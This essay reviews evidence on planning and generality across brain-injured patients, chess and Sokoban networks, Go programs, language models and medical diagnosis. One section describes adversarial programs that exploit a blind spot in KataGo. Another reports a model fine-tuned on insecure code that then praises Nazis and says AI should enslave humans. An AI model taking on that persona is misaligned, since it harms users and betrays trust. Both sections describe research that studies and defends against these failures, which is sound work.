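Shallice and Burgess sent the patients to a London shopping street with a list of errands. The errands were to buy a few things, such as a loaf of brown bread, be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting, and find out simple facts, such as the price of tomatoes. The rules included spending as little as possible and not going into a shop without buying something. Healthy people managed this fairly well. The patients left errands undone, broke rules and worked inefficiently.

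The patients found each errand easy, but they struggled to choose an order, keep several aims in mind, and switch from one to another when nothing in the street reminded them to. Shallice and Burgess thought the patients formed the right intentions but failed to return to them later.

These patients show that a person can have a high IQ and still plan poorly, so a correlation between chess skill and IQ, whether high or low, is an unreliable guide to how much general planning ability chess players need. Their case also suggests that performing a familiar task takes much less planning than organising one's own practice, which is rather like doing a list of errands without reminders. But the patients had learned to shop long before their injuries, so their case doesn't show whether someone who can't plan could acquire a difficult skill.

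In 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman studied an architect with an injury to his right frontal lobe. His case fits the question more closely because his skill was a demanding profession. The researchers asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same task to another architect with similar experience.

The injured architect still knew a great deal about architecture, and he used that knowledge well while working out what the problem was. But he didn't begin a preliminary design until about two-thirds of the way through the session. He produced three separate fragments, didn't develop any of them, and left the ideas he had talked about earlier out of his sketches. The other architect moved steadily from rough ideas to a detailed plan.

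The injured man might still have looked like an expert on a test of architectural knowledge, but he could no longer design buildings like one. His case suggests that experts' skill includes more than what they know, much as a doctor who recognises a disease at once may still have trouble managing the patient's treatment. It also counts against the idea, at least for open-ended work, that people need general ability only while they are learning a skill. He had finished learning his profession years earlier, and he still couldn't practise it properly without whatever the injury had destroyed.

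The architect may have lost a general ability to plan, as the patients with the errands seem to have, or something he had learned specifically for designing buildings. Comparing two architects can't show which. His failure also doesn't imply that a chess master with the same injury would do as badly at chess. The rules of chess supply the goal and the possible moves, and the clock forces a decision every few minutes. The architect had to decide for himself what would count as a good laboratory, which ideas to pursue, and when to stop thinking about the problem and start drawing.

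## Chess programs that play without search

In many chess programs, the search is a separate piece of software built around a trained network. Programmers can switch it off, let the network choose the moves by itself, and measure how much worse the program plays. Nobody can run the same test on a human chess master, because there is no way to remove the master's ability to look ahead and leave the rest of the skill intact.

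A high rating alone wouldn't show whether the skill requires planning, because the network may have learned something like search internally, as Yudkowsky would expect. So researchers have also looked inside these networks to see how they choose moves.

### Teaching a network what search would find

Amortised planning moves the search from play to training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

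Ruoss and colleagues then trained a network with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict these values. The network takes a position $s$ and a move $a$, and gives a probability for each of 128 ranges between a 0% and a 100% chance of winning. If $z_i$ is the middle of range $i$, the predicted value of the move is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} z_i \, P(z_i \mid s,a),$$

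and the policy picks the legal move with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

This resembles the formula for planning one step ahead, but the program has no separate model of the game. It doesn't generate the position a move leads to or try out the opponent's replies. The network's estimate has to contain whatever Stockfish found by looking ahead.

Memorising Stockfish's answers wouldn't be enough to play well, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. Only 14.7% of the positions in a set of test games also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. For a set of 10,000 chess puzzles the overlap was 1.33%, and the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles with every move correct. These results clearly show that a compact policy can play chess to a high standard by picking up regularities that hold across many positions, which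 the counter game left open.

The network sometimes failed to finish off a won game. When a player is far ahead, many moves have a value close to 100%, so the network's estimates barely distinguish between them. The network also carries no plan over from one move to the next. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters chose a checkmate in five moves over a checkmate in three, and nothing ensured that it would follow through on the longer one. A won game could end in a draw or even a loss this way.

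The researchers worked around this by using Stockfish to choose some of the moves. Whenever the network's five best moves all had a value above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. So the network had some help from search in the situations where following a plan mattered most.

### What leaving out search costs

In fast games on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People often resign when they are losing badly, whereas programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Because few people on Lichess play against programs, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

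Elo ratings predict scores only among players who compete with each other, directly or through common opponents. To see what search is worth, we need programs from a single tournament. Ruoss and colleagues ran one that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
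| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data | – | – | 2711 |

Leela's network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. In normal play, Leela uses both to guide a search that repeatedly extends the most promising lines, and it then plays the move it has examined most often. The table shows its rating with 400 of these extensions per move.

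Search makes chess programs much stronger. Leela would score about 4 points on average in 100 games against the same program with search if it used only its policy, and about 7 if it used only its value. The network that learned from Stockfish would score about 9 against Stockfish.

Playing by value alone also involves a little search. Leela must use the rules to generate the position after each legal move before its network can evaluate it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search of depth one. In the tournament, this step gained Leela 126 points and AlphaZero 215. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the usual advantage on puzzles at about 150 points. Playing by policy alone is therefore the cleanest test of what a network can do without planning during play.

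More search keeps helping, though by less and less. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports on a program whose policy alone had a rating of 1658. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 3251, but the last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points. The strongest programs all search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a computer rating list in April 2026 had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. (These ratings are on different scales from those in the table.)

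Occasionally a network evaluates a position more accurately than an enormous search does. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish still rated the game as completely won after examining 11 billion positions, and continued to do so for more than 100 moves. One of Monroe and Chalmers's networks, with no search, estimated a 76% chance of a draw and assigned 93% probability to the only move that held the position.

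### The planning that went into the training

Leela's policy learns from search just as directly as the network that copied Stockfish. Leela plays games against itself, using search, and counts how often it examines each move. If $N(s,a)$ is the count for move $a$ in position $s$, training adjusts the policy towards

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}.$$

If a search uses 300 of its 400 simulations on one move, the network's training target for that move is 75%. The network learns to predict in one step how a search would divide its simulations among the possible moves.

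Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that all the recent networks that play at up to master strength with almost no search learned by imitating a stronger but slower teacher. They tried to get further without a teacher by having a recent Leela network play against itself with no search and rewarding it for winning. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, give or take 8, but they warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain.

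That was a short training run, so a longer one might do better. But the starting network already contained what earlier searches had found. Searchless chess is therefore good evidence that a system can act without running a search, but not that anyone could produce the same skill without planning at some stage. This is close to Drexler's distinction between learning and competence, since the developers run the search and could release only the network.

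### Is any searchless network superhuman?

The rating of 2895 comes from fast online games, so it can't be compared directly with 2882, the highest rating any human has reached in ordinary tournament chess (Magnus Carlsen, in 2014). Miłosz and colleagues note that online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of the same strength, and they avoid calling even the best searchless networks grandmasters.

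None of these networks has been tested at the slow pace of serious tournaments. The only reported results against humans outside Lichess blitz come from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which the network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Slow games would be a much harder test, because people play better when they have time to look ahead, while a network that chooses its move in a single step gains nothing from extra time.

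The newest Leela networks are stronger than the one that learned from Stockfish. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 2374 for the policy alone and 2466 for the value alone, compared with 2299 for the older network on the same scale. If these gains held in games against humans on Lichess, the new ratings would be about 2970 and 3060. The paper estimates that the strongest human players are rated roughly 3000, though the exact figure depends on the rating system.

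That calculation is shaky, because an advantage over other programs may not carry over to people. I would guess the best searchless networks are close to the best humans at blitz, and possibly better, but no one has shown this. There is hardly any evidence about slow chess. So chess hasn't yet confirmed the prediction that a network can be superhuman without search, although the best programs that use search became superhuman long ago.

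The networks do fall short in deep positions, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Leela policy on positions where one side can force checkmate in a given number of moves:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the policy alone | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of this decline. The average success rate per move would also have to fall from about 99.4% in the two-move problems to 90% in the five-move ones, even though a five-move problem becomes a four-move problem once the network has played the first move correctly. Still, the network finds more than three-quarters of the four-move checkmates without searching, so it must either be doing more than matching positions to familiar patterns or have learned very good patterns.

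### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela's network looks ahead. The network has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and updates them in 15 layers before it chooses a move. Researchers can therefore examine what information the network holds about a particular square.

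In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move makes no sense to a player who doesn't see the rook move coming. So if the network looks ahead, what it holds about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. (The researchers count each side's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third.)

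"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Each puzzle has a second version with a small change, such as a missing piece, that alters Leela's preferred move but makes little difference to the weaker network. In a method called activation patching, Leela is run on both versions, and its activations for one square are copied from the altered version into the original. If Leela then becomes less likely to choose the right move, that square must have held information the network needed.

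They measured the effect in log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

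Another test interfered with attention, the mechanism that passes information between squares. In one part of the twelfth layer, a single number controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 other connections in that part at once had a much smaller effect. Information about the third move apparently travels back to the first move's square, where it is used to choose the current move.

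The researchers also trained a probe, a very simple program that tries to predict the third move from the activations. It found the right square 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe wasn't just solving the puzzles itself.

The probe gives the most striking number, but the other two tests are better evidence because their interventions changed what Leela did. A network could contain information about a future move without using it. All three tests used difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also don't show that it compares different lines, as a search would.

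Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how Leela handles alternative lines, using 609 positions in which it was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network evaluates alternative moves by what comes later, which is part of what search does.

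Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both sides. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, so the network has some information about the end of a four-move checkmate. The signal for the seventh move was weak, but stronger than in a random network. How the network handled a position depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in checkmate.

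Cruz concedes that none of this can distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. I think the evidence that Leela's network looks ahead is convincing if look-ahead is defined broadly as any use of information about future moves. It is much less clear whether the network carries out anything like a systematic search.

### Right moves that the network doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela often doesn't play the right move even after working it out. They took the part of the network that turns the final activations into a move and applied it to the activations after each earlier layer, which shows what Leela would play if it stopped there. Its rating would be 609 after the first layer, 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 after all 15.

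Later layers usually improve Leela's choice of move, but not always. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first and the final layer replaced it with a wrong one. In 87% of these puzzles, the right move sacrificed material or prepared to, and in about two-thirds of them Leela played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, often in two moves.

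The look-ahead still seemed to work on these puzzles. The researchers repeated the patching, attention and probe tests on them and got similar results, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The network's value output was also higher for the right move in 97% of cases. So Leela would have solved most of these puzzles if it had chosen moves by value instead of policy.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to play cautiously. They measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that made the player's own king safer or reduced the opponent's threats, and found that the last layers shifted towards safety. To test whether this shift caused the errors, they worked out which change in the activations would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the final layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

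Leela's network probably gets these puzzles wrong because caution works well in most games and the network applies it too widely. The training is less likely to have taught it the wrong answers. When the researchers ran the search used in Leela's training on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move, so the training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up.

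Steering Leela toward bolder moves does not always improve its play. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles are also unusual positions, because people select them for their brilliant solutions. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their Leela network only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating in actual games fell by 258 points.

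These results show that it is risky to infer what a system will do from what researchers find inside it. Anyone who found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the move would have been wrong 8,648 times. Judging Leela only by its answers is just as risky, because a tester might conclude that it can't find a two-move checkmate when a small push is enough to make it play one.

MacDermott's distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do applies even to a program that only plays chess. The distinction also makes failed tests weaker evidence that a system can't plan. However, the steering experiments used only one network, and Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the last layers produce the caution.

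### Planning without a teacher

Leela's network was trained to imitate a search, so it isn't very surprising that it learned to look ahead. A better test of whether training tends to produce planning would use a network that wasn't trained on the results of a search. Researchers have studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

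The network learned by trial and error from reward. It had no built-in model of the game and no search program, but its design helped by letting it pass information through the same layers several times before each move and keep a memory between moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from the network, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

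When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate and it solved more levels. It began to benefit from these extra steps at about the same point in training as the routes appeared.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same goal. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to mark the short way as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. The player took the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of the same size to the activations succeeded much less often.

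This is stronger evidence of planning than anyone has for Leela. The network forms a plan, revises it when it won't work, and acts on it. Its plans also worked in some situations it hadn't trained on, such as levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared partway through.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar Sokoban network does this. Parts of its memory work like maps of the board, each for one direction. A high number on a square of a "right" map means that a box there should go right. When the researchers erased what 59 of these maps had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 parts of its memory lowered the rate by 10.5%.

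The network extends a route by applying a simple rule to every square at once. If a box should go right from one square, the rule raises the number on the next square to the right. Other rules turn the route around corners or build it backwards from a target. Walls add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

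Nobody programmed these rules, so training can produce planning without being designed to. This is evidence against the idea that systems trained on narrow tasks will rely on habits alone, but it doesn't show that they acquire a general ability to plan. The network could only see Sokoban boards and move a Sokoban player, and Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether other kinds of networks would learn to plan in other environments.

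The mechanism makes it hard to see how this planning could spread to other tasks. Leela's look-ahead has a similar limitation, since it relies partly on attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook, which would be no use for an unrelated task such as planning a holiday. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the patterns for the piece that makes the third move, so that they carried no information onward from the square where it lands, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

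The Sokoban network can't fully adjust to a bigger warehouse by itself. It trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 board its routes faded before they were complete. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve the level by making the rules that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

In the counter game, the model and the search were separate, so a programmer could adapt the search program to new rules by changing one number in its model. In the Sokoban network, the two are largely the same. The rule that extends a route one square to the right also encodes the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square. If boxes slid until they hit a wall, a programmer could not adapt the network by changing a single number, and it would probably have to learn to plan again.

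## How far skill spreads in specialised and general AI systems

The Sokoban network learned to plan, but only for Sokoban. A small network in a toy warehouse may be weak evidence about AI systems that do valuable work. Systems built for one job have mostly remained limited to it, however good they became. Language models are harder to judge, because they could already do many things before anyone trained them on a particular task.

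### Folding proteins and proving theorems

AlphaFold is probably the best example of valuable skill without planning. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to measure in a laboratory. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and the matching sequences of related proteins. If two places in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into atom positions by training on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had already measured.

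AlphaFold refines its prediction by passing it back through the network several times, but it never compares courses of action. Its task is like diagnosing a patient from a complete set of findings. Its inability to plan a holiday is little evidence that it lacks general planning ability, since it has no way to receive the request, but nothing in its training rewarded planning either.

DeepMind's AlphaProof plans, but only within formal proofs. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The situation is what remains to be proved, and the possible actions are proof steps. Lean acts as a perfect model because it computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step. A network proposes promising steps and estimates how much work remains, and a search like AlphaZero's explores them. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million statements, which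 a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. It was not superhuman, because some problems took it up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. But it closely resembles the theorem-prover that Yudkowsky conceded might work without being agentic, which would learn proof patterns from practice while an outer program directed the search.

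For its hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on those first. Programmers wrote this fixed procedure, which works only on statements in Lean, although a student who did the same would count as planning their own practice.

### A blind spot in Go

Skill can fail to spread even within a single game. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself and normally plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it. These attackers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check which move its network rated highest in any position. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

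The most successful attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually doesn't react until it is too late. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to beat the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million, the attacker still won 72%.

The attacker scores 97% against KataGo but loses to ordinary amateurs, because it can exploit one mistake that KataGo makes and do little else. This ability can't be captured by an Elo rating, which treats strength as a single quantity. By the Elo formula, a player with that score should be about 600 points stronger than KataGo.

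Wang and colleagues found that human experts could also learn to exploit the mistake and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a strong amateur.

More search gives limited help because it relies on the network's evaluation of the positions where it stops. If the network wrongly rates the ring of stones as safe in all of them, the search repeats that mistake in its evaluation of the current position. KataGo detects the danger only when it searches far enough ahead to reach the capture.

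Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the new version no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues tried alternating between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. They also built a Go program with a different kind of network, in case the old kind was to blame. All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

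| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with examples of the attack in its training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but attackers could beat them again with a slightly different ring. Human players hardly notice the differences between these rings and handle them all easily. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

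The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The newest version tested dates from May 2024. Current versions may be harder to beat, but the results so far give little reason to assume the weakness has gone.

KataGo therefore became superhuman on average without learning something that a novice can pick up from a short explanation. This supports the view that narrow skill doesn't need general problem-solving, but it also shows what general ability is good for. A person who lost to this trick a few times would ask what had gone wrong and start watching for rings. KataGo can't do this between games, and it keeps losing in the same way until someone retrains it. (The comparison is slightly unfair to KataGo, because nobody has trained a program on millions of games against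 one unchanging human.)

### Training on mathematics

People who practise one skill hardly improve at unrelated ones. Language models might be different, because training on one task changes parameters they use for everything else.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model trained on a great deal of text but with little training in answering questions. They then trained two copies of it only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement, attempting problems and getting a reward for correct answers. The other learned to imitate a larger model's solutions.

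| Test | Before (%) | After reinforcement (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

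After practising only mathematics, both copies of the model got about six times as many questions right on ACPBench, a planning test with questions such as which actions are possible in a given situation. This would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view if the gain came from better planning, but the low starting score may just mean that the model hadn't yet learned to give its answers in the form the test requires.

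A later experiment makes this more likely. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and its average score on twelve other tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, its score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. But most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A copy trained to imitate a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below guessing, presumably because most of its answers were in the wrong form. On a test about choosing flights that meet a list of conditions, which is closer to everyday planning, reinforcement learning barely changed the score, from 34.7% to 34.8%.

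Huan and colleagues concluded that skill learned through reinforcement learning spreads to other tasks much better than skill learned through imitation. Hou and colleagues found that the comparison was unfair, because the reinforcement learning model made eight attempts at each problem, while the imitating model was trained on only one solution. When they trained the imitating model on about 138,000 attempts, as many as in reinforcement learning, it roughly matched the reinforcement learning model on other tasks. The larger collection also contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, so variety in the training data may matter more than the training method.

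The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. On many other tasks, one model got better and the other got worse. They also gave the Qwen model 240 questions, 16 times each, before and after training. It used an average of 3.2 different approaches per question before training and 2.7 after, although about 13% of its later answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in its earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results were mixed because reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model tends to use. Training on mathematics would then help with tasks that need the same strategies and hurt on tasks that need different ones.

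Other experiments are just as mixed. In *GCPO* (2026), training one model on mathematics lowered its score for using software tools by 15 points but affected its programming less. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four subjects improved a model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly when it trained on them directly. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on puzzles could then solve 36% of hard mathematics problems given repeated attempts, up from 16%.

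Training on one task affects performance on unrelated tasks more in language models than in people, and the effect can be harmful. But these models had all been trained on text about nearly every subject before the new training began, so the improvements could come from abilities they already had. Testing whether mathematics alone produces wider skill would require starting with an untrained network.

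In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained networks from random parameters on worked solutions to either mathematical or programming problems. One mathematical network solved 43% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 67% for a network of the same size that was first trained on general text. The networks trained from random parameters on one subject solved no problems in the other.

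This result appears to fit Drexler's view that narrow training produces narrow skill, but the networks first trained on general text also scored close to zero in the subject left out of their later training. One of them solved about 13% of a set of programming problems before its mathematical training and only 0.2% afterwards. It could probably still program, but may have answered programming questions as if they were mathematical ones, without writing a program that the test could run. The low scores therefore show that training can strongly affect how a model responds, but not which abilities it lacks.

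### Training on insecure code

A model's character can spread from one task to others more easily than its skills. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but when asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also sometimes praised the Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues first reported the experiment in February 2025, and they and others have since extended it.

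The effect didn't appear when the people in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. The answers were the same in both cases, so the spread seems to depend on what they imply, given the request, about the writer's character. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too. Betley and colleagues also describe later work in which researchers found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then affected answers on other subjects.

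Training on bad advice about other subjects can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied a lot from question to question. Betley and colleagues found more harmful answers when questions resembled the training examples, such as when the model had to write its answer as computer code.

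Stronger models seem to change more. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to turn a capable model into a specialist by training it on one task, because the training may change much more than its skill at that task. (Mixing in harmless examples helps. In one study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear.)

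But training on insecure code didn't give GPT-4o any new general ability. The model could already write a speech in praise of dictators, and the training made it more likely to. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as scattered, with no goal behind it, and they don't claim that answers to eight questions predict real harm. In MacDermott's terms, the experiment shows a tendency spreading, not an ability. This spread also requires a model that has already learned what malicious people are like. AlphaFold could be trained to predict protein structures badly, but it has learned nothing about malicious people that such training could draw out.

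### A general model proves the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a precise prediction about how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many people considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

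Alpöge published the proof in Lean, so computers could check it at once. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), reviewers from two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked it within a day and declared "full confidence" in it. On the web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that every part of the 17-million-line proof passed his own checks, including in a second checking program that other people had written independently. Five days after the announcement, Alpöge's colleagues and Claude published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

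Alpöge and Claude both contributed a lot. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and knew roughly where to look for the same combination in the real problem. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, drawing on areas of mathematics that Alpöge didn't know well. He is still working to understand parts of the proof. The main steps took about six weeks.

It is hard to say how much of the planning Claude did. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work towards a promising approach, but Claude did more than fill in routine steps. One of its suggestions, about how many times to repeat a key construction, surprised Alpöge so much that he expects it to amaze other mathematicians.

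### Choosing tests for patients

Medical diagnosis is a more direct test of planning, provided that the findings are not all given at the start. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. A doctor or a model began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis.

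In a study by Nori and colleagues, 21 doctors correctly diagnosed about 20% of their cases. OpenAI's o3, a general language model, did far better but ordered many expensive tests. The researchers then wrote a program that had o3 act as a panel of doctors with different roles, including one who monitored costs. With this program, o3 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly and spent about 70% less than it had alone, and about 20% less than the doctors. o3 already had the medical knowledge, and the program improved how it planned the investigation.

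The comparison exaggerates the gap between the model and doctors in ordinary practice. The doctors were generalists who had to work without colleagues, books or the internet, and the journal picks cases because they are unusual. The exercise also left out treating patients, which is the part of medicine that needs the most planning. It does show, however, that a general model can both choose and interpret tests.

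### What Ngo and Yudkowsky got right

Ngo expected machines to become superhuman at proving theorems and at much scientific work while they were still far from general agents. He was right that they would prove famous theorems before they could take over the world. But he was extrapolating from chess, Go and protein folding, where the successful systems were less general than people had expected, and the system that succeeded on the Riemann hypothesis was general.

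Ngo also said it would be a warning sign if language models needed training in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason. Hassid and colleagues describe developers now training models in thousands of such environments. GPT-3 could reason a little without this training, so it wasn't strictly necessary, but developers evidently found that it helped a great deal. By Ngo's standard, that is a reason to be less optimistic about the prospect of models that understand a lot without being agentic.

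Yudkowsky got the order of events right. He was comfortable with a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, and he would have been very surprised if nanotechnology had been easier for AI than frontier mathematics.

Claude, the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis, was general from the beginning because Anthropic trained it on text about nearly everything. He might cite its generality as support for his view, but he argued that getting good at hard problems would make a system general. Claude's success at mathematics therefore doesn't test whether a system that learns to drive red cars also learns to drive blue ones.

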